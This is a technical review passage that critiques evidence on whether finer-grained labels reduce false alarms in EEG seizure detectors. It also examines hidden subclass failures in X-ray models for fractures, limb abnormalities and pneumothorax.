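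The children's gain of 8.3 points is harder to interpret because none of the labels describes age. The model may have learned age indirectly. Different mixes of staff wrote the notes at the two hospitals, so a model that has to predict the notes may learn features that separate children from adults. Those features would help if seizures look different at different ages, but the benefit would have little to do with confusing abnormalities. Groups with low scores also have more room to improve, whatever the cause.

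The p-values do not account for variation between training runs. All three models with extra labels beat the binary model overall, so an unlucky binary run is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Differences in single rows deserve more caution.

The version with abnormal attributes scored 91.4, practically the same as the full model, so the nine labels removed from it added little. This suggests a narrower conclusion than Saab and colleagues' claim that labels for abnormal activity matter most. The removed labels were drowsiness, sleep, arousal, jerking, tapping, respiration, the heartbeat, and open and closed eyes. Unless that list is incomplete, the "abnormal" version kept "awake", "quiet" and the posterior dominant rhythm, which is the normal rhythm at the back of the head in a relaxed, awake person. It also kept movement artefact, which staff noted almost twice as often as spikes, so the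 comparison does not show whether the model needed artefact labels.

Spikes and slowing are the labels most relevant to the hypothesis, since expert readers have to tell both from seizures. Adding them produced 2.8 of the 5.9 points, but the score for generalised spike-and-wave seizures fell by nearly 12 points. With 53 seizures and perhaps a single training run, chance may be enough to explain the fall. Competition in the softmax could also be responsible, because these seizures consist largely of spikes and the "spike" output would take probability away from "seizure". However, the score for focal spike-and-wave seizures, which also contain spikes, rose by 5 points, and the full model had a spike output without the same drop.

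### False alarms on abnormal clips

The narrow version of the hypothesis concerns false alarms on abnormal clips that are not seizures, and these became less common. Saab and colleagues report significant falls in FPR for unknown abnormalities, slowing and clips that technicians had mislabelled as seizures, but the overall FPR fell too.

| | Binary model | Multilabel model |
|---|---|---|
| FPR on unknown abnormalities | 0.15 | 0.08 |
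| Overall FPR | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Difference | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Ratio | 1.9 | 4 |

After retraining with finer labels, the absolute difference between the error rate on abnormal clips and the overall rate barely changed, and the relative difference doubled. If the coarse label had mainly caused trouble on abnormal clips, the two rates should have moved closer together. The mislabelled clips may follow the same pattern. The published abstract gives an 8-point fall on "non-epileptiform abnormalities". If this refers to the mislabelled clips, as the 19-point excess in the same abstract does, their FPR fell from 0.27 to 0.19 but rose from about three times the overall rate to about nine times.

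The figures do not show the concentrated improvement that the hypothesis predicts, but they don't refute it. Unknown abnormalities may include many inherently hard clips, which would limit any improvement, and the label "unknown abnormality" can give a model little information about what a clip shows.

They also depend on each model's alarm threshold. If both models had followed the stated rule, the comparison would be reasonable, because each would flag 1,244 test clips and the one with fewer false alarms would catch more seizures. The multilabel model's figure is consistent with the rule. An FPR of 0.02 on 36,344 non-seizure clips means about 730 false alarms, which leaves about 500 flags for real seizures, or roughly 40% of them. The binary model's FPR of 0.08 is too high to fit the rule.

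So the binary model probably had a looser threshold, unless the rates come from a different selection of clips. Using the same cut-off for both models could have this effect, because the multilabel softmax divides the probability among 26 outputs instead of two. Its seizure scores would tend to be lower, so fewer clips would exceed the cut-off even if the model ranked them no better.

A stricter threshold alone could account for the whole reported fall in the false positive rate (FPR) on unknown abnormalities. For a rough calculation, suppose the binary model's scores for non-seizure clips follow a bell curve, and its scores for unknown abnormalities follow the same curve shifted upwards. The model's two reported rates, 0.08 overall and 0.15 on unknown abnormalities, determine the size of the shift. Raising the threshold until the overall FPR is 0.02 would then lower the rate on unknown abnormalities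 to about 0.05, below the multilabel model's 0.08. The binary model would miss more seizures at that threshold, so this does not make it the better detector.

Saab and colleagues also set each model's threshold so that it caught the same share of seizures (50%, 80% or 90%), then counted the false alarms in 24 hours of EEG. This comparison is fairer because neither model can look better simply by raising fewer alarms of every kind. An alarm counted as false if it came more than one minute from the real onset or, in a more lenient version, more than five. In all six settings, the multilabel model raised about half as many false alarms, which suggests that the fourfold drop in overall FPR exaggerates the improvement.

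Halving the false alarms would matter to the people who have to check them, but it adds little to the AUROC results as evidence about the cause. If the scores for seizures and non-seizures follow bell curves of equal width, a rise in AUROC from 85.6 to 91.5 by itself implies 1.6 to 2.5 times fewer false alarms at these levels of recall. The count also doesn't separate false alarms by attribute. Doing so at equal recall would test the hypothesis much more directly, but Saab and colleagues report attributes only at the uncertain thresholds.

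The other piece of evidence is a two-dimensional map of the models' internal features. Clips with spikes, slowing and other abnormalities form tighter clusters in the multilabel model, which is to be expected because it was trained to recognise them. The map does not show whether the model uses these abnormalities to rule out seizures.

### Other reasons the extra labels might help

The added clinical distinctions may explain only part of the large AUROC gain. Extra tasks can also act as regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits accidental patterns in its training data. If regularisation produced the gain, the content of the labels might hardly matter. The simplest check would be to train the detector with 25 uninformative extra labels, but Saab and colleagues do not report such a control.

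*ALOHA* (2019), a study of malware detection, trained a network to classify files as malicious or benign and added outputs for the verdicts of individual antivirus vendors, the number of vendors that flagged the file, and 11 descriptive tags. With all of these outputs, the network caught 92% of malicious files at a false positive rate of one in a thousand, compared with 86% without them. As controls, the researchers replaced the added labels with an effectively random label computed from each file's contents or, in other runs, with a second copy of the main label. Neither significantly improved detection. Having the network predict the copied label as a number seemed to make detection worse.

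*Leveraging Turn-taking Dynamics for Intent Recognition in Multi-party Conversations* (2026) reports a similar check with language models. The researchers shuffled the values of an extra target among the training examples, and every model did worse than with the real values. Two of the three language models also did worse than with no extra task. In the theory and simulations of *Generalization in multitask deep neural classifiers* (2019), the benefit of an extra task grew as it became more closely related to the main one, and clean but unrelated tasks did harm. An arbitrary set of 25 extra outputs would therefore probably not have worked for the Stanford detector.

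An extra task can be informative even if it doesn't name any subclass. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) trained networks to fill in hidden parts of the input as well as perform their main task. On a set of online comments, accuracy on the worst group rose from 51.6% to 58.3% without group labels, but the spread between runs was about 6 points. On a set of bird photographs, the method made no difference. Their explanation is that reconstructing the input can draw a network away from shortcuts if the capacity of the layers the tasks share is limited.

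An equivalent control for EEG would train the detector to predict the next few seconds of signal as well as to recognise seizures. If that closed the gaps as well as the 25 clinical labels did, naming the clinical states would not be important to the improvement. The idea is plausible, because training a model to forecast EEG improved its performance on rare seizure types in work that Saab and colleagues cite.

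Noise in the seizure labels is another possible reason. In 2020 Saab and colleagues reported precision as low as 0.37 for the staff's seizure notes, so a network trained on those notes alone may learn from many wrong labels. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) shows that a reliable extra task can limit this kind of damage. The researchers corrupted the labels of an image collection to varying degrees and also trained the network to predict how far each image had been rotated. With this extra task, errors rose more slowly as the labels got worse.

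Rotation labels are always correct, unlike notes typed during a recording. Still, several of the notes are probably more reliable than "sz", because a technician knows whether the flashing light was on or the patient was overbreathing. If these labels help mainly by reducing the effect of bad seizure labels, they should help less once the seizure labels are accurate. Training both models on expert seizure labels would test this, but the 408 onsets in the Stanford expert training set are probably too few.

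### Earlier and later experiments

In a small experiment at Temple University, von Weltin, Ahsan and colleagues (2018, *Electroencephalographic Slowing*) had already tried adding slowing to a seizure detector's training. They had found that slowing was a major source of false alarms, and suspected that the annotations caused part of the problem, because the slow waves at the end of a seizure are usually labelled as part of the seizure. They collected 100 ten-second clips each of seizures, slowing and other background (including artefacts), and trained a simple neural network on different combinations.

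| Training clips | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity, unshuffled | Specificity, unshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure, background | 43.7% | 87.6% | 31.5% | 84.7% |
| Seizure, slowing | 73.2% | 93.6% | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Seizure, slowing, background as three classes | 77.2% | 92.2% | 64.6% | 95.6% |

von Weltin and colleagues emphasise the rise in sensitivity from 43% to 77%. But the three-class network had extra clips as well as an extra label, and most of the rise had already appeared in a two-class network that used slowing in place of background. Without shuffling the files before dividing them into training and test sets, the three-class network was less sensitive than that two-class one. The missing comparison is a network trained on all 300 clips with slowing and background under one "no seizure" label. When they used the new clips to prepare a larger detector for training,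 it failed to detect any seizures, so the experiment offers little support for either side.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Stanford comparison, which kept the recordings and model the same and changed only the detail of the labels, but several come close. In *Towards Unified Multi-task EEG Analysis with Low-Rank Adaptation*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one network on six tasks, including seizure detection, emotion recognition and sleep staging. When the tasks shared everything except their output layers, balanced accuracy on seizures (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from 82% to 75%. Giving each task some parameters of its own raised it to 87%.

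The drop suggests that extra tasks can interfere with each other, but it does not contradict the Stanford result. The six tasks came from different datasets, while Saab and colleagues' labels described the same recordings. Dai and colleagues also tested seizure detection on only two cases from their dataset.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-FM-Bench*, trained networks jointly on 14 datasets and found that this often reduced overfitting, especially where data were scarce, but worsened results on some tasks. The datasets included the Temple slowing collection and a seizure dataset. As in the study by Dai and colleagues, each task came with its own recordings, so better results could come from more data, regularisation or the content of the labels. The reduced overfitting does make the regularisation explanation more plausible for EEG.

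Other researchers have tried to reduce false alarms without adding clinical labels. *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales* (2025) describes SpikeNet2, which detects spikes between seizures. To deal with artefacts that look like spikes, its developers used hard-negative mining, which means finding the negative examples a model gets wrong and training on them more. Applying this method to the Stanford binary model would help show how much of the multilabel gain came from learning more from difficult negatives.

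Changing the architecture can also greatly reduce the number of artefacts a detector flags. *MCLF* compares six seizure detectors on events that annotators at Temple had labelled as artefact, eye movement or background. The weakest design flagged 14.9% of the artefacts and the best 1.9%. The events come from a collection without a seizure class, so the comparison presumably counts epileptiform discharges as correct detections. If so, a detector could score well and still confuse spikes with seizures.

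Foundation models are a more ambitious alternative. They learn general features from large amounts of unlabelled EEG before researchers adapt them to a particular task. In principle, they could learn features that training on a yes-or-no label does little to encourage. The evidence so far is mixed. On one seizure dataset, *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) reports an average AUROC 19.5% higher than that of ordinary supervised models after full retraining. But *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), which covers a wider range of EEG tasks, found that smaller specialist models were more accurate on average. *Recasting Visual Language Models as EEG Foundation Models for Clinical Neurodiagnostics* (2026) concludes that foundation models have an advantage only when there is plenty of labelled data for the task.

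Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on seizures in *NeuroAtlas*, using seven datasets with about 9,000 seizures. They kept each pretrained network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its features. Most networks scored close to a network with random, untrained weights. All the labels were binary, so the study doesn't show whether finer labels help, but it is relevant to how far to trust a result from one institution. The best model varied by dataset, and AUROC ranked the models differently from a measure based on detected seizures and false alarms per hour. On that second measure, every model lost between a quarter and nearly half of its performance when the classifier had no labels from the hospital or dataset under test. Saab and colleagues trained and tested both of their models at the same two Stanford hospitals, and they acknowledge that their text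 patterns may not work on notes written elsewhere.

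## Artefacts mistaken for seizures in newborns and wearable devices

Saab and colleagues identified which clips set off false alarms from staff notes, which omit many artefacts. Temko, Thomas and colleagues (2011), in *EEG-based neonatal seizure detection with Support Vector Machines*, had taken the slower approach of examining the EEG behind every false alarm. Their detector was for newborns, whose seizures often produce no outward signs. They built it from 268 hours of recordings of 17 babies in intensive care in Cork, which contained 705 seizures, and did not remove any artefacts.

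The detector cuts each EEG channel into eight-second pieces and reduces each piece to 55 numbers, including amplitude and power in various frequency bands. A support vector machine, a type of classifier, turns these numbers into a probability of seizure. The detector smooths the probabilities over about a minute and raises an alarm if any channel crosses a threshold. Temko and colleagues tested the detector on each baby after training it on the other 16. It found 89% of seizures at about one false alarm an hour.

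That setting produced 277 false alarms. Mathieson, Rennie and colleagues (2016, *In-depth performance analysis of an EEG based neonatal seizure detection algorithm*) attributed about 50% of them to ordinary background activity, 45% to artefacts and 5% to seizure-like activity. Temko and colleagues note that their system had no component for artefacts, which were "only implicitly tackled" as part of the non-seizure class. They therefore attribute only the background errors to the detector, which is generous because the other errors also set off the alarm. They suggest running an artefact classifier before the detector or alongside it.

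The artefact alarms may be due to the coarse label, but they may also be due to the training sample. Temko and colleagues drew 10,000 non-seizure pieces at random from all the training babies and channels. There were roughly 1.5 million to choose from, so about one in 150 went into training. In one of their examples, a six-minute breathing artefact triggered the detector in one channel. An artefact that long would supply 90 pieces, and a random draw would on average pick fewer than one of them.

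A third possible explanation is that the detector filters out the signal that best identifies a detached electrode, the most common artefact behind the false alarms. A loose electrode picks up mains electricity, which usually produces a strong 50 Hz signal. The detector removes everything above 12.8 Hz because newborn seizures occur at lower frequencies. The slower interference that remains can look like a seizure. One detached electrode went unfixed for more than three hours and caused over ten separate alarms. Labelling those pieces of the recording "electrode off" would not restore the 50 Hz signal.

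The seizure-like 5% were mostly or entirely correct detections. They were runs of seizure activity lasting 10 to 15 seconds, which the neurophysiologists had not marked because longer seizures surrounded them. The neurophysiologists agreed that these were also seizures when Temko and colleagues consulted them again.

Temko and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the detector made a given error because the training data had too few examples of that activity or because the activity's features resembled a seizure's. They leave the question to later work.

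### One baby, 232 false alarms

Mathieson, Rennie and colleagues examined an early version of ANSeR, the clinical system that grew out of this detector, on 1,263 hours of EEG from 20 newborns. This time, breathing was the most common cause of false alarms. At the most sensitive of three settings, it caused 278 false alarms, 232 of them in a single baby. Sweat, which produces slow, irregular waves, caused 149, of which 104 came from another baby.

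A false alarm rate for "breathing artefact" may come mostly from one patient, which is a problem for any comparison of subclasses, including the ones at Stanford. False alarms with no visible artefact were spread over more babies, and in about 60% of them the background was highly rhythmic.

A stricter threshold removed most of the false alarms caused by sweat but fewer of those caused by breathing. Breathing is so regular that the detector often gives it a high probability of being a seizure.

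A later version of the detector was changed to reduce false alarms from persistent artefacts. Mathieson, Stevenson and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of an automated seizure detection algorithm for term neonates*, tested it on 4,060 hours of unedited EEG from 70 babies. At the settings they considered acceptable for clinical use, it found 53–75% of seizures with 0.04–0.36 false alarms an hour. Two babies still had high false alarm rates because of breathing and pulse artefacts. A human reader can recognise both because they have the same rhythm as the breathing and heart traces recorded alongside the EEG. The detector used only the EEG, so giving it those two traces might help more than finer labels would.

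### A gate in front of the detector

In *Minimizing artifact-induced false-alarms for seizure detection in wearable EEG devices* (2024), Ingolfsson, Benatti and colleagues built a separate artefact classifier of the kind Temko and colleagues had suggested. Artefacts are a bigger problem in wearable devices than in hospital because the devices have few electrodes and their users move around. Ingolfsson and colleagues cite one false alarm a day as the most that users typically accept.

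Their system has two stages, both using gradient-boosted trees (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before). The first stage checks for artefacts in a window of a few seconds of EEG from four channels at the sides of the head. They included the signal's energy above 80 Hz as an input because they reasoned that strong activity at such frequencies does not come from the brain. If the first stage finds no artefact, the second classifies the window as seizure or non-seizure.

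Ingolfsson and colleagues had no dataset with labels for both seizures and artefacts, so they trained the artefact detector on a Temple University collection with 12 types of artefact label and the seizure detector on CHB-MIT, a public collection of children's recordings from Boston. To test the combination, they ran the seizure detector on the Temple recordings, with and without the artefact detector before it.

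Without rescaling, the seizure detector had a 50% chance of calling a normal Temple window a seizure. After Ingolfsson and colleagues standardised both datasets, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, this fell to 0.04%. Artefacts still caused 22.9 false alarms an hour. Running the artefact detector first cut this rate by 96%, to 1.0 an hour.

This is strong evidence that artefacts caused the false alarms, since normal recordings from the same hospital caused hardly any. It is weaker evidence about the coarse label, because Ingolfsson and colleagues describe CHB-MIT as having nearly no artefacts, so the seizure detector had few examples from which to learn that artefacts count as "no seizure". A detector trained with the same binary label and plenty of artefacts among its negatives might have done much better.

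That is hard to test, because if the Temple artefacts were added to the Boston training set, every added artefact would come from one hospital and every seizure from the other. The model could learn to tell the hospitals apart, which would produce excellent results on the combined data but fail elsewhere. The two-stage design avoids this problem by training the stages separately.

The test also favours the artefact detector, which was tested on the collection it was trained on, while the seizure detector was tested on recordings from an unfamiliar hospital. The test included no Temple seizures, so it cannot show whether the rescaled seizure detector would still find them. This gap is serious because seizure detectors can perform much worse on recordings from a new hospital. *PySeizure* (Chybowski, Abdullateef and colleagues, 2025) trained several seizure detectors on CHB-MIT and combined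 their outputs. The combined detector's AUROC was about 0.90 on held-out CHB-MIT patients but only 0.61 on Temple's seizure collection.

Even if the result held in daily life, one false alarm an hour is 24 a day.

### What the gate costs

Ingolfsson and colleagues also ran the artefact detector on the Boston seizures, and it classified about 20% of the seizure data as artefact. They do not report how many whole seizures the combined system would miss as a result. Most of the lost windows were near the start of a seizure. The researchers estimate an average loss of 1.2 windows per seizure, or a delay of about 4.8 seconds. They expect smoothing to make up for most of the scattered losses, so that less than 5% of seizure windows could affect sensitivity.

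The 20% loss and the figure of 1.2 windows are hard to reconcile. Seizures in this collection typically last about a minute, or 15 four-second windows, so a 20% loss would mean about three windows per seizure. The lower figure may leave out some of the scattered losses. An average is also a poor guide for patients with short seizures. One child's seizures lasted under nine seconds on average, so losing even one window could mean missing a seizure altogether.

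Ingolfsson and colleagues think 20% is an overestimate caused by mixing datasets, because the artefact detector also rejected 13.8% of normal Boston EEG. Their second experiment gives some reason to doubt this. It avoided mixing datasets by using a different Temple collection with labels for both artefacts and epileptiform discharges between seizures. False alarms fell from 6,362 to 290, but the artefact detector rejected about 30% of the discharges. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because brief discharges may be easier to confuse with artefacts than seizures are.

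Both experiments used EEGs recorded with conventional electrodes in hospitals, not with a wearable device, and the researchers kept only the four channels that a wearable might have. They also tested the seizure detector alone on six adults in a Lausanne epilepsy unit. Most false alarms there came while patients were awake, peaking at around nine in the morning, which the researchers suggest might be when patients showered and brushed their teeth. People do many more activities than these at home.

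### Discarding artefacts or learning to recognise them

The effect of a gate is easy to write down. Suppose it lets through a share $g_k$ of windows of type $k$, and the seizure detector flags a share $a_k$ of those. The final alarm rate for that type is

$$\text{alarm rate}_k = g_k \, a_k$$

We want $g_k$ to be small for artefacts. For seizures, the same product is the share of seizure windows detected, which cannot exceed $g_k$. If the gate rejects 20% of seizure windows, no improvement to the second stage can raise that share above 80%. The system can still detect most seizures, because it doesn't need to detect every window of a seizure.

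Spikes, slowing and rhythmic background come from the brain, so an artefact gate correctly lets them through, and the detector can still classify them as seizures. In the Cork data, a perfect gate would have lowered the false alarm rate from 1.03 an hour to about 0.57 by removing the 45% of false alarms due to artefacts. The Stanford alarms on unknown abnormalities and slowing would presumably also have remained.

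The gate fails worst when a seizure causes the artefact. It may correctly detect muscle artefact in a window recorded during a convulsion, but discarding that window also discards the seizure. Ingolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts, like changes in heart rate, can have diagnostic value, and they suggest that future systems use them.

A single model that detects both seizures and muscle activity, like the 26-label Stanford detector, can in principle report both in the same window. To learn this, it needs examples where the two occur together and are both labelled. If nearly all the muscle examples come from patients who are chewing or talking, the model may learn that muscle activity rules out a seizure and make the same mistake as the gate. If most come from convulsions, it may learn that muscle activity indicates a seizure.

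The gate is better suited to a detached electrode. An output of "no seizure" would be misleading because the channel is not recording the brain. A clinician needs to know that the electrode has come off, and a separate artefact detector can report it. This works only if the device shows the warning instead of silently dropping the data.

Cleaning a window of EEG is a compromise between keeping it unchanged and discarding it. *An Active Dry-Contact Continuous EEG Monitoring System for Seizure Detection Applications* (2025) describes a method that splits the EEG into components and uses a neural network to label each one as artefact or not. In principle, this can remove an eye movement and keep a seizure that happens at the same time. But the usual way of splitting the signal, independent component analysis, cannot extract more components than there are channels. Ingolfsson and colleagues point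 out that with three or four electrodes, brain activity and artefacts may not separate cleanly.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Most seizure detectors still learn from a binary label, as Kartali, Machidon and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Detection of Epileptic Seizures from EEG*. Their own model, which also uses a binary label, found 78% of seizures at 1.59 false alarms an hour, after they had adjusted the alarm threshold for each test patient. A survey, *From Handcrafted Features to Functional Edge Learning* (2026), describes the standard procedure as removing artefacts and then classifying what remains.

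Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-independent seizure detection via expert-labeled EEG*, also trained a binary model and show some of its remaining mistakes. One false alarm came from high-voltage muscle artefact and another from rhythmic chewing. Two more came from patterns that evolved like a seizure but appeared at only one electrode. The muscle example is from CHB-MIT, so even that collection contains artefacts.

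The error may have causes other than the label. Chung and colleagues removed non-seizure windows from the training data if the voltage swung by more than 1,000 microvolts or the signal dropped out for over a second, but they tested the model on whole recordings, which can include such windows. If the muscle artefact was above that voltage limit, the training data contained nothing like it labelled "no seizure". The model also processes one channel at a time, in two-second windows, so it cannot compare the pattern across neighbouring electrodes, and an "artefact" label would not change that.

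Across 20 CHB-MIT patients, the model detected 80% of seizures, with an average of 1.13 false alarms an hour. The false alarm rate again varied widely between patients. Dividing each patient's false alarms by the hours recorded gives about one every three hours for one child and more than four an hour for another. As in the study by Kartali and colleagues, the researchers tuned the threshold for each patient, so a device with one fixed setting would probably do worse.

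For newborns, much more data may reduce the need for artefact labels. Hogan, Mathieson and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling convolutional neural networks achieves expert level seizure detection in neonatal EEG*, trained and tested a network on over 50,000 hours of single-channel EEG with 12,402 seizures, then validated it on two other groups of babies. A collection that size should contain many more examples of uncommon artefacts than Temko and colleagues' 10,000 pieces. A breakdown of the false alarms by cause would be needed to show whether the larger dataset solved the problem with breathing and loose electrodes.

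### The shortage of artefact labels

Little public data is available for training one model on both seizures and artefacts. EPFL's *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms* lists four public scalp EEG collections with expert seizure labels, at least 10 patients and at least 100 hours of recording. The table adds the two Temple collections that Ingolfsson and colleagues used for artefacts.

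| Collection | Size | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | 982 hours | 198 seizures |
| Temple seizure corpus | 1,476 hours | 4,029 seizures, with type and channel |
| Siena | 128 hours | 47 seizures |
| SeizeIT1 | 4,211 hours | 182 seizures, with type and location |
| Temple artefact corpus | 310 recordings | 12 types of artefact |
| Temple event corpus | One-second segments | Epileptiform discharges, eye movement, other artefact, background |

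The file format that EPFL proposes has the same imbalance. It includes codes for many types of seizure, down to the patient's awareness and movements, but a recording without seizures gets the single code "bckg", for background. This code is enough to score a detector but not to find out what triggers its false alarms.

Research on artefacts doesn't fill the gap, because it usually uses a coarse label too. Akama, Connelly and colleagues (2025) point out in *SSDLabeler* that most artefact detectors only separate clean EEG from contaminated EEG. Ingolfsson and colleagues' gate reached its headline accuracy of 94% on this binary task, although its training data had 12 artefact types. Of the 58 studies of wearable EEG in *A Systematic Review of Techniques for Artifact Detection and Artifact Category Identification*, only two tried to identify the category of artefact. Eye artefacts made up the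 largest share of the cases studied, at 37%, compared with 23% for muscle artefacts.

Akama and colleagues tried to address the shortage by making labelled examples. They extracted artefacts from real recordings and added them, several at a time, to clean EEG, then trained a model to recognise each type. On recordings of people asked to blink, move their heads or clench their jaws, average accuracy rose from 62% with ordinary training data to 81% with the artificial mixtures, but accuracy for muscle artefacts fell from 46% to 37%. The researchers suggest that their method may not extract muscle activity consistently, or that muscle artefacts vary too much.

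## Fractures, abnormal limbs and collapsed lungs on X-ray

In X-ray datasets, the class that groups many different cases together is often the positive one, whereas in the EEG studies it was mainly "no seizure". "Fracture", for example, covers everything from a faint crack to a shattered bone, and a model can do well on average by finding the obvious ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared how three models trained on yes-or-no labels performed on subclasses in three X-ray collections, covering hip fractures, abnormal arms and hands, and collapsed lungs. They did not retrain any of the models on finer labels, so the study shows that performance differed between subclasses but does not isolate the cause.

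A model is likely to do worse on a subclass that is rare, badly labelled or subtle in appearance, or that lacks a misleading clue present in the other cases. A subtle fracture may be hard to detect because it is too faint at the image's resolution, or it may be visible only through features that the model never learned.

### Three ways to find hidden subclasses

The most direct method is to list the subclasses in advance and have an expert label them, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. Only the test images need these labels, so it takes much less work than relabelling a training set. A professional body could also publish a standard list, so that developers report results for the same subclasses. But the list may omit an important subclass, and new treatments or diseases can make any list out of date.

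In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for patterns and then labels only the subclasses that seem to cause errors. This takes less work and can reveal subclasses nobody thought to list. But it depends heavily on the auditor's ability to spot patterns, and a rare subclass may appear too few times for anyone to notice.

The third method is clustering. Just before its final decision, a neural network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and images with similar lists tend to have something in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the images of each class into two, three, four and five clusters using k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups around central points. For each number of clusters, they took the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.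 Someone still has to look at the images to work out what distinguishes the clusters, and a subclass whose images are scattered among the others won't form a cluster.

### Hip fractures

The hip model came from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and had an AUROC of 0.994. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, labelled 643 fractures by location and by how far the bone had moved. Most of the location names refer to the trochanters, two bony bumps near the top of the thigh bone.

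| Subclass | Fractures | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All fractures | 643 | 0.981 |
| Just below the head of the bone | 169 | 0.987 |
| Neck of the bone ("cervical") | 81 | 0.911 |
| Around the trochanters | 319 | 0.997 |
| Below the trochanters | 29 | 0.957 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 0.983 |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 1.000 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |

Only the cervical and subtle fractures had a significantly lower sensitivity than the whole set. Cervical fractures make up 13% of the total but account for about seven of the twelve that the model missed. (These counts are estimates, because some of the sensitivities don't match the number of fractures. No whole number of detections out of 29 gives 0.957, for example.)

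Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that the model did worse on cervical fractures because they are rare. But fractures below the trochanters are rarer still, and the model found a larger share of them. This is weak evidence against their explanation, because there were only 29 such cases. Another possible explanation is that the cervical group contains many of the subtle fractures, since the labels for location and displacement overlap. Splitting the cervical fractures by displacement would help to settle this.

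The subtle fractures are also rare, but the most likely explanation for the lower sensitivity is that they are hard to see. A radiologist called them subtle for that reason, so lower sensitivity was largely to be expected. The difficulty may not be absolute, since a radiologist could presumably see most of these fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that subtle fractures are especially hard to detect on images that have been shrunk, as is common before training. Sharper images might therefore help more than a separate "subtle fracture" label.

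In this dataset, the differences in sensitivity at the chosen threshold were significant, but the differences in AUROC were not. At a much looser threshold, where the model would flag half of the patients without a fracture, it found every cervical fracture and 95% of the subtle fractures. A hospital could catch more cervical and subtle fractures without any new labels by accepting more false alarms.

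### Abnormal limbs

The second collection, MURA, contains X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands from Stanford. Radiologists marked each case as normal or abnormal during their ordinary work. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) reviewed 714 of the cases again and recorded what was wrong in each. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then used these cases to test a model trained on the other 13,942. Its AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal hardware such as plates and joint replacements, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease (wear of the joints).

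| Subclass of "abnormal" | Share of abnormal cases | Share that the original labels marked abnormal | Model's sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal hardware | 11% | 85% | 1.00 |
| Fracture | 30% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Degenerative disease | 43% | 60% | 0.80 |

The model did worst on the most common subclass and best on the rarest, hardware, so rarity cannot explain these results. Label quality doesn't fully explain them either, since the labels for hardware were less accurate than those for fractures. The model probably did well on hardware despite both disadvantages because metal is brighter than anything else on an X-ray.

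The labels are an obvious possible explanation for the result on degenerative disease. The radiologists had marked 40% of these cases as normal. Members of the Stanford team told Oakden-Rayner privately that many radiologists took "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. The dataset does not include ages, so the audit could not check this.

As with the technicians' seizure notes, labels missing at random would not change how the model ranks images, given enough data. But if the radiologists mainly did not mark mild cases as abnormal, as "normal for age" implies, the model would learn that mild wear is normal. Mild wear is also the hardest to see, so poor labels and inherent difficulty would affect the same images, and the AUROC of 0.76 does not distinguish their effects.

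Of the three datasets, this one has the clearest case for task underspecification, although the mechanism differs from the one Saab and colleagues proposed. Because the label was only "abnormal", each radiologist had to decide whether ordinary wear counted. A separate box for degenerative change would have removed that decision and probably made the labels more accurate, although finer labels cannot correct errors already in a dataset. The gap matters little in practice, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

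Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested rarity and label errors directly, using a standard set of small photographs with 20 broad classes, each with five equally common subclasses. They trained the model only on the broad classes. Removing three-quarters of the dolphins from the training data lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the whole class of marine mammals fell by only four percentage points. Giving a quarter of the dolphins random labels lowered accuracy on dolphins to 73%. For mountains, the same two changes lowered accuracy from 90% to 71% and 73% respectively.

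Both problems can clearly reduce performance on a subclass while barely changing the average. But even before these changes, some subclasses scored more than 30 points below their class as a whole, although every subclass was equally common. When the researchers shuffled the subclass names within each class, the variation between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so most of it was not due to chance. Some subclasses may have been harder to recognize visually, or the broad labels may have caused the variation. Retraining with all 100 subclasses as labels would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

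### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited the errors of a model trained on 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. They then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Detection matters more for patients without a drain, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas patients with a drain have already been diagnosed.

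The coarse label probably contributed to the model's use of the drain as a shortcut. A computer program had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and a report can mention a pneumothorax that treatment has already resolved. In the audit of public datasets, Oakden-Rayner found that images with drains often showed no other sign of a collapsed lung. In those images, the drain was the best visible evidence for the label. Because "pneumothorax" covered both patients with visible trapped air and patients being treated for it, a model could get many of the labels right by recognising the treatment.

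It is unclear how common drains are in this collection. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of pneumothorax cases in the test set have them. However, the scores of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without average to the overall 0.87 only if about 59% of cases have drains, assuming the same negatives throughout. In a different sample from the collection, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found drains in 50% of men and 43% of women with the pneumothorax label, though some of their drain labels came from people without medical training.

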